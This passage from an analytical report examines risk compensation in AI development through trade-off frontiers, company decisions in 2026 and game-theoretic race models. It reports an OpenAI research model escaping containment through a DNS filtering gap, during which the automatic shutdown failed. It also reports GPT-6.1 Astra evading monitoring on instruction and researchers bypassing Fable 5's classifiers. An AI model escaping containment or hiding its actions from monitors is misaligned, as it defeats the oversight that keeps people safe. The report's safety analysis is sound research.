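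An earlier example shows how misleading the graph could be. A developer for whom the value of performance levels off chose a performance of 0.50 and a safety of 0.75. With technology that cut the risk by three quarters, it chose a performance of 0.91 and a safety of 0.79. Suppose these are two companies, one with the old technology and one with the new. A line through their two systems slopes upward, as if each unit of performance added 0.1 units of safety. But at its chosen point, the first company would lose safety at a rate of 1 unit per extra unit of performance, and the second at a rate of about 0.45.

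The same problem affects comparisons between models from one developer. Google DeepMind may have used better techniques for Gemini 4 Neon than for Gemini 3.8 Flash, put more effort into preventing cheating, or both. The published rates are consistent with all three explanations. They show that a more capable model doesn't have to cheat more than a less capable one, but the company might have made Gemini 4 Neon even more capable if it had accepted more risk.

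### What an experiment on curvature would need

A laboratory could trace a frontier by training versions of one model, with the same computing budget, to at least five levels of safety. At each level, it would try several methods and keep the version that performs best, because any single method may fall short of the frontier. In the example above, a laboratory that tried only W-DOOR would have inferred a steep trade-off, although null-space training produced almost none. Even the best known methods give only a lower limit on the performance possible at each level of safety.

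The laboratory would also need to measure safety precisely. On the frontier s = 1 − p^n, halfway to the performance ceiling, safety is 75% when n is 2, 53% when n is 1.1 and 50% when the frontier is straight. With 1,000 test questions, the margin of error around 50% is about 3 points either way. That is easily enough to distinguish the first frontier from the other two, but barely enough to tell those two apart. Retraining the model from a different random start would add more variation. Yet in the earlier examples with a fixed exchange rate, small pressures had the largest effects when the frontier was nearly straight.

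The frontier's curvature depends on the units, so laboratories should measure performance in units that developers value, such as what customers would pay for the finished work. Safety scores need similar care because they usually count all harmful answers equally, although one answer about a weapon could matter more than thousands of insults.

Rare disasters are the hardest harms to include in a measured frontier. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, a laboratory would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Researchers can instead measure steps that must precede a disaster, such as breaking out of a test environment or helping with part of a weapon, and estimate how often these would lead to serious harm. The resulting frontier would depend heavily on that estimate.

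A new safety technique might remove the same share of risk from every version, or it might mainly reduce the performance lost in the safer ones. Developers respond differently to these two shifts. Researchers could tell them apart by repeating the whole experiment after the technique appears, but not by measuring only the version that a company released.

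## What developers did when safety became cheaper

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held systems back for what they said were safety reasons, which made risk compensation possible. They released or restarted most of these systems after improving their safeguards.

### What companies held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. About two months later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

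OpenAI held back training and internal use as well as releases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. The company paused staff access after seeing failures its tests had missed, and restored it after improving its monitoring. When engineers replayed some of the earlier misbehaviour, the new monitoring caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged the misbehaviour that went undetected to be minor.

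In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models because of the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. One large training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

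The next pause began after an OpenAI model escaped containment on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026) adds that the model first tested the connection by asking for the capital of France. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided to train a new model to replace the escaped one.

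Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The new training environments have no internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for ways out of them, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports two further measures from November. A job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

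OpenAI also gave up performance for safety when it delayed a model that was nearly ready to sell. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

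Calls to slow the whole industry are weaker evidence, because a company can support a slowdown without slowing down. After Amodei's essay of 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* counts more than 1,300 computer scientists who signed an open letter on the subject. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon". 罗 accepts that the incidents were real but points out that the companies calling for a slowdown were in the lead, and a slowdown might help keep them there. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026, which he attributed to unfinished safety work, is harder to dismiss because it delays a large payment to investors.

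### Signs that companies were near the ceiling

Both companies were short of computing power while they held systems back. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy Astra use, the same week Altman discussed a coordinated pause with his staff. Anthropic at first included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, and planned to restore it when the company had enough capacity.

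A company without enough chips to serve everyone loses less by keeping an expensive model from most customers. Mythos Preview, for example, cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5. Pausing a training run may also free chips for paying customers. Some decisions that look cautious could therefore be ways to ration chips.

The two announced training pauses were also short, lasting about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, although some work stayed on hold for longer. If OpenAI held back in no other way, its system was probably close to the most capable it could have trained, and risk compensation in training would be small. For example, suppose a developer in Trammell's model, with k = 1 and a performance ceiling of 3, has chosen a performance of 2.8. Doubling safety work would raise safety from 0.48 to 0.69 if performance stayed the same. The developer instead raises performance to the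 ceiling, but safety still reaches 0.67.

Access is different, because for two months Anthropic offered a model to only a small group when it could have sold it to millions of people. It allowed far less use of the model's strongest hacking abilities than it could have, so better safeguards could change its behaviour a lot. The shortage of chips limits total use but does little to limit dangerous use. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes), ten million tokens would cost an attacker $500.

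### When a wider release raises risk

Releasing a system to more people does not always increase the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives a model to a few trusted organisations, and criminals using stolen accounts try to misuse it five times a year and succeed every time. The company then develops a filter and opens the model to everyone. Criminals now make 5,000 attempts a year and succeed whenever the filter misses an attempt.

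The offset is the share of the potential safety gain that the wider release uses up:

offset = (r₂ − r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)

Here r₀ is the risk before the filter, r₁ is the risk if the company adds the filter but keeps the old restrictions, and r₂ is the risk after the general release. An offset of 0 means the company keeps the whole gain as safety, and an offset of 1 means risk returns to its old level.

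| Attempts the filter stops | Attacks a year, release still restricted | Attacks a year, general release | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05 | 50 | 10.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 5 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In every row, the filter makes each attempt far less likely to succeed, and the company releases the model to the same people. Yet total risk rises tenfold in the first row, stays the same in the second, and falls by 90% in the third. A company can truthfully say its model is much harder to misuse even as the number of successful attacks rises. The calculation assumes that every successful attack does equal harm, which would be wrong if the new model is more capable than the old one.

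### Training on human feedback

Trammell suggests that training on human feedback may have made some AI companies comfortable releasing more capable models, and OpenAI's early decisions fit this. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers who wanted to use GPT-3, then its main language model, and credited progress in safety, including models that followed instructions better. In January 2022, it made models trained with human feedback the default for developers. That November, it opened ChatGPT, also trained this way, to the public.

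The new models were safer in ordinary use. In OpenAI's tests, they produced about a quarter fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. But when testers asked for toxic text, the new models produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, because they were better at following instructions.

Net risk could have risen or fallen, and nobody measured total harm before and after. Each ordinary conversation became less likely to go wrong, but far more people were having them, and deliberate misuse became easier in at least one respect.

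It is also unclear how much of the wider release was due to safety. The same training made the models much more useful. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Even a company that cared nothing about safety would have wanted to release such a product. Human feedback may also have helped companies build more advanced systems. Trammell treats this as a separate effect from making companies more comfortable with the risk.

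### Relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions

In October 2025 Altman described something close to risk compensation. He wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about users' mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. He promised a version with more personality within weeks and, from December, erotica for adults who had verified their age.

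OpenAI reported later that month that an update had made unsatisfactory replies 65% to 80% less common in its tests of conversations about mental health. In November it released GPT-5.1, which was warmer by default and offered a choice of personalities. But it postponed erotica from December into 2026, so it did not immediately use all the freedom Altman had said the new tools gave it.

If the tests reflect real use, OpenAI could relax its restrictions a lot after the update before harm returned to its old level. After a 65% fall in bad replies, sensitive conversations would have to become 2.9 times as common, or bad replies 2.9 times as harmful, to cancel the gain. After an 80% fall, either would have to increase fivefold. A warmer chatbot could plausibly increase both, since people may confide in it more and take its replies more seriously. OpenAI has not published figures on actual harm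 that would show whether net risk rose or fell.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that handled unsafe requests more safely in its own tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones. It also applied the limits for users under 18 more consistently. These results suggest that the frontier moved outward and that OpenAI took part of the gain as safety and part as performance. However, they cover replies to test requests, not what happened to people who used ChatGPT.

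### The general release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clearest case of a company releasing a capability after building safeguards for it. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. The difference is that Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When one flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

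Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test.

If the classifiers worked perfectly, they would allow a wider release with no added risk on the subjects they cover, because a criminal would get only the answers that Opus 4.8 already gave. The extra risk comes from requests the classifiers miss and dangers they do not look for. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 showed about the same general tendency to misbehave as Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 can work alone for longer, so an equally rare failure might do more damage.

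Anthropic also gave up some performance for safety. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and temporarily sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. Falling back to that model reduced performance less than refusing the requests would have. Suppose a refusal loses the whole value of a request and an answer from Opus 4.8 loses a fifth of it. Anthropic can then flag five times as many harmless requests for the same total loss. This matches the earlier result that developers choose more safety when they lose less performance by doing so, even though Anthropic was also releasing the model to many more people.

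Three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreigners' access to both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not check nationalities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, so this bypass probably added little risk. Access returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

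Criticism, rather than any improvement in safety techniques, led Anthropic to reverse a different restriction. The company had secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed this policy a day after the launch, when researchers accused it of sabotage.

The available evidence does not show whether Fable 5 raised total risk. It gave many more people a chance to find a serious jailbreak than the restricted release of Mythos Preview did, but it was almost certainly much safer than a general release without new safeguards.

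### GPT-6 Astra and a more dangerous model

OpenAI followed a similar course with Astra, but its published tests show more clearly how much the safeguards improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8.

Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol, and was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. If each successful request became 4.8 times as harmful, and criminals made as many attempts as before, the refusals alone would leave total risk unchanged. OpenAI added other protections and initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. As Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes, the company accepted that this would also block some legitimate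 defensive work.

Astra was safer than Sol by one measure but not by another. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded when researchers told it to evade monitoring. A model that misbehaves less often but hides it better could be safer or more dangerous, depending on how often it misbehaves in real use. OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra, which it did on 3 September.

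### Why these cases do not give the size of the offset

In each case a company improved its safeguards and then allowed more. This would fit risk compensation, but it would also fit a careful company that had always planned to release a system once it was safe. We would need to know what the company would have done otherwise to tell how much the safeguards changed its decision. Without the safeguards, Anthropic might have kept Mythos-level abilities restricted for years, or a rival's release might have pushed it to go ahead by the autumn anyway.

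Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Astra were all more capable than the models before them, but companies had been releasing stronger models every few months for years, so a release that follows a new safeguard may have been due anyway. A simple comparison over time would also miss any case where the burden of safeguards led a company to release a weaker model than it otherwise would have.

The explanations come mainly from the companies, which have reasons to attribute releases to better safety and delays to caution. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly". Goldman notes that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's account may still be true, but an upcoming share sale and a better classifier would both have encouraged a launch in June.

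These are also cases that companies chose to publicise. A company would not announce a safety technique that led it to do nothing new, so the published record probably overstates how often better safeguards lead to wider releases.

### Data that would measure the offset

Measuring the offset requires all three risks in the formula, and at present outsiders have only parts of them.

| Quantity | What researchers would need |
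|---|---|
| r₀, the risk before | Attempts at misuse, the share that succeed and the harm from each, under the old safeguards and restrictions |
| r₁, the risk with better safeguards but no response | Tests of the new safeguards on the old model, with the old users and permissions |
| r₂, the risk after the response | The same counts for the new model, with its new users and permissions |

Companies' reports usually lack the middle row. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol changes both the model and its safeguards. Testing each model with each set of safeguards would separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the extra capability. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 comes closer, because they are the same model with different safeguards, but it cannot show what Anthropic would have released if the new classifiers had failed.

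Before testing a new safeguard, a company could give an outside assessor two plans for what it will release, to whom and when, one for if the safeguard works and one for if it doesn't. The difference between the plans would be an estimate of how the company responds to a working safeguard. The assessors who now work inside OpenAI could hold such plans and check them against what the company later does. A company might still write a plan that makes it look cautious, so assessors would also need its records of computing power and of models it trained but never released.

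Comparing companies would be more convincing. An outside laboratory that developed a new safeguard could give it to several developers in random order, a few months apart, and track what each one released. Those still waiting would show how fast capabilities and access were growing without it. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, staff and ideas move between them, and withholding a useful safeguard for months could cause harm.

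Serious incidents are also too rare for researchers to get a quick answer. If successful attacks rose from five a year to ten, researchers would need about three years of data on each side of the change to be reasonably confident that the increase was not due to chance. Companies are unlikely to leave their models and safeguards unchanged for that long. Counting near misses instead would give larger numbers, but the comparison would be fair only if companies searched for them equally hard before and after the change.

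## How rivals' responses change the result

When one developer gives up safety for performance, its rivals may have to do the same or fall behind. Most formal work on this problem starts from the AI race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out the model's equations. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, and the team with the highest c − s wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets zero.

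Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The laggard's expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard prefers to lose only if s is at most Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4.

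The table shows what happens in this example when both teams get a better safety technique.

| Improvement | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Performance cost of safety halved | 0.80 |
| Risk cut by a sixth at every level of performance | 0.33 |
| Risk cut by a quarter at every level of performance | 0.40 |
| Risk cut by half at every level of performance | 0.60 |

As with a single developer, the effect depends on the kind of improvement. A small proportional cut in risk makes the winner less safe, because the laggard gives up less safety by overtaking and the leader has to drop precautions to stay ahead. Once the cut reaches one sixth, the laggard has no precautions left to drop, and any further cut makes the winner safer.

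Lower enmity also makes the winner safer, because the laggard is less bothered by losing. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which every company promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner donates half, and the companies consider money going to good causes instead of to themselves 20% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the winner's safety rises from 0.40 to 0.72.

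### When safer technology leads both sides to use it

Companies choose only once in the 2016 race, the trade-off web app, and the models of computing prices and crowded markets. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two rival states can instead wait and learn. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait or use the technology fully, which means using the most capable version its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can also use the technology partially, which means using a weaker version that it understands better.

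Full use gives a state a better chance of winning than partial use does, but it also carries a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state has a reason to wait for level 3, where the technology is perfectly safe and always works, but its rival may win first. A disaster reduces each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

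In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Each use of the partial version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The table shows what both sides do as full use becomes safer. The last column comes from solving the model with the example's other values, including a 25% chance of learning in each period.

| Disaster risk per full use | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Total risk of disaster |
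|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Partial use | 3.7% |
| 18% | Partial use | Waits | Full use | 9.4% |
| 16% | Full use | Full use | Full use | 17% |
| 10% | Full use | Full use | Full use | 11% |
| 6% | Full use | Full use | Full use | 6.4% |

Both sides hold back when the risk per use is above about 20%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader uses the weaker version. Below about 17%, both sides always use the technology fully. Lowering the risk per use from 25% to 16% therefore raises the total risk more than fourfold. Further reductions in the risk per use lower the total risk, because neither side has a more reckless option left. But even at 6% per use, the total risk is higher than when full use was so dangerous that nobody tried it.

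Safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is higher, because rivals are already less cautious and so have less caution to give up in response. If enmity is 0.6, both sides use the technology fully whenever the risk per use is below about 31%. Lowering the risk per use from 25% to 16% then reduces the total risk from 27% to 17%. The more hostile race is still never safer than the friendlier one.

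These figures are for the least risky equilibrium, and real rivals may fail to coordinate on it. The paper is also a preliminary draft from 2022, though economists still cite it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes delay sharing safety results until those results would reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. The second suggestion resembles Trammell's advice to concentrate on moderately capable systems.

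The gap between the two sides also affects how much risk each takes. According to Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or has weak technology, waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap. A very hostile laggard with workable technology gambles straight away, and the leader may then take more risk to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Helping such a laggard catch up can make both sides safer, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a system it understands better.

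### When faster safety progress leads to restraint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Two companies each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change their speed at any time. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, may jump as soon as a company crosses the threshold and may also grow as the company moves further above it.

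A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's. If both companies start at the threshold, they can both race, or they can both pace, which means developing exactly as fast as the threshold moves.

In the simplest case, the hazard jumps to λ at the threshold and then stays constant. If both companies race, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). But the hazard reduces expected profits at rate λ. Both companies therefore prefer pacing if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

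This does not rule out a race, because each company may expect the other to race regardless of its own choice. A company with a lead can still avoid the risk by staying at the threshold until its rival catches up. Because the rival advances either way, the company gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α by waiting. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.3.

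| Speed of safety progress g | Pacing possible if the hazard is at least | Racing possible if the hazard is at most | Result with a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours restraint because a company gives up less growth by staying at the threshold. In the middle row, with a discount rate of 3, each company's expected profits would be about 5% higher if both paced. But if each expects the other to race, neither can get this result by slowing down on its own.

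With a constant hazard, fast enough safety progress eliminates the race, but it may not if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold. When g is 0.99, racing companies need 100 units of time to get one unit above the threshold, so the risk stays small for a long time. The gain from racing is just as small, and the two shrink together as g approaches 1. With the same profits and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium however close g is to 1, as long as each unit of distance adds no more than 4 to the hazard. If the hazard instead jumps at the threshold, racing stops being an equilibrium once g is close enough to 1, because even a tiny distance above the threshold then carries a risk that outweighs the gain.

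Pacing also depends on how soon companies learn about each other's new models. If models stay secret before release, a company can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing works only if this delay is short enough. At high levels it works with any delay, because racing isn't worth the risk even in secret. Assessors who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models could shorten the delay, even if they found no safety problems.

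### Why the two models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "safer". Stafford and colleagues model a reduction in the risk of using a technology that its users do not fully understand, while Fudenberg and Koh model faster research into making a given capability completely safe. A filter that catches half the failures of a poorly understood system is an example of the first, and learning sooner how to build the system properly is an example of the second.

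The two models roughly agree when they consider the same kind of improvement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that a lower hazard favours racing. If g is 0.8 and the hazard is 0.6, only pacing is an equilibrium, and the companies run no risk. If a technique cuts the hazard by three quarters, to 0.15, only racing is an equilibrium, and the companies face a risk of disaster that they previously avoided. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, faster learning slightly favours restraint too. Doubling the chance that each side learns in a period lowers the risk at which the laggard starts holding back from 17% per use to about 15%.

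The models also differ in how a race ends. In the race between states, one successful use of the technology decides the race, so the loser cannot respond. In the race between companies, profits continue, either company can pause and resume, and each can punish the other for speeding up. The companies can also take a completely safe path and still make a profit. Faster safety research is less likely to produce restraint if AI development is more like a contest for one decisive advantage, or if nobody can tell where the safety threshold is.

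### How the prize for winning speeds up the race

Gan's model of racing companies can produce either response. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Slower development leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate before the most dangerous stage. The table shows what three companies do as safety research becomes more productive. They always use 5% of their computing power for safety, so they can use at most 95% for capability research.

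| Productivity of safety research | Share spent on capability research | Risk if the share stayed at 50% | Risk with the share companies choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 86% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 32% | 44% |

At the lowest productivity, a delay adds too little safety to be worthwhile, so companies race as fast as they can. A moderate improvement in productivity makes waiting worthwhile, and they slow down. With further improvement, less danger remains for a delay to remove, so they speed up again. In the last three rows, this risk compensation offsets between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, so the companies still end up safer.

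Gan also works out why companies race so fast. He adds up the danger in each month to get a cumulative hazard, then calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce it before a company will accept the delay. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points. Only 0.25 points of this come from preferring earlier profits to later ones, and another 0.5 come from the hazard externality, meaning that each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger its own research creates. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for a commercial prize that a faster company is more likely to win. Under a common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff, a reduction of just 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay.

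The contest's share of the total risk depends on which cause one removes first.

| Situation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Companies race | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger from its own research, but the contest remains | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize, but the externality remains | 12% |
| Common rule for all companies | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first. If companies have already stopped ignoring part of the danger, it closes only 39%, because they have already slowed down a lot. The average across the two orders is 65%. The contest and the ignored danger reinforce each other, since a company that ignores two thirds of the danger will accept more of it for the same chance at the prize.

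These percentages depend on assumed numbers. The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the risk of a full-speed race is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

When one company cuts back on research, its rivals cut back by less. If one of the three adopts the very low research share that the common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The total risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if all three followed the rule. Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In his model, even if the accord led every company to spend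 25% of its computing power on safety, they would increase capability research to 75%, and the risk would still be 54%.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

All these results assume that companies calculate their best response to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually respond. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival technology companies, and their main analysis covers 338 of them.

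In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and if they tied, they split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

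The table shows a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length of a race under these rules, if both players make the same choice every time.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player restricted to these two strategies does best by matching the rival. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win, and it added only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum risk was 90%. Expected earnings in that case were about 99 units, which may be one reason the maximum risk made little difference to behaviour.

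After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, a comparison they had planned in advance. They added the 10% group later.

This allows a rough estimate of risk compensation. If players had kept choosing Unsafe 56% of the time, lowering the maximum risk from 60% to 10% would have cut a typical winner's risk from about 33% to 5.6%. Because they chose Unsafe more often, it fell only to 6.4%. By the earlier formula, this offset only about 3% of the expected reduction. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested the groups at different times, and 69% of players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

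The opponent's last move had a much clearer effect. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 70%. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The researchers had not planned this analysis. In the regression they had planned, the opponent's effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was significant in only some versions of the analysis.

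The experiment also leaves out the main reason for restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which is that either side's mistake can ruin both. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and losers faced no risk. Players may respond differently when they share the danger.

### When one company's safety replaces another's

When one company in a race does less on safety, the others tend to do less too. But when companies build a product together, one may do less because another has to do more. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a general-purpose developer and the specialists that adapt its system can each make the final product safer. They share the product's revenue, which rises with its safety.

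A simple version with one specialist measures safety as an amount rather than a probability and does not include performance. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. Each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. The table shows how they respond when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
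|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With a minimum of 0.40, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the law requires the specialist to bring the product up to the standard. The final product is then less safe than it would be without the law. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist has this effect. The paper proves that such a range exists for any split of the revenue that gives both companies a share. In a larger simulation that also includes performance, a rule for specialists alone lowered safety in two of three industries.

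The last row shows that rules for both companies can double safety and raise both profits. The companies could not rely on a private promise to reach this result, because once the developer had added 0.50, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.50. The developer would expect this and have less reason to invest.
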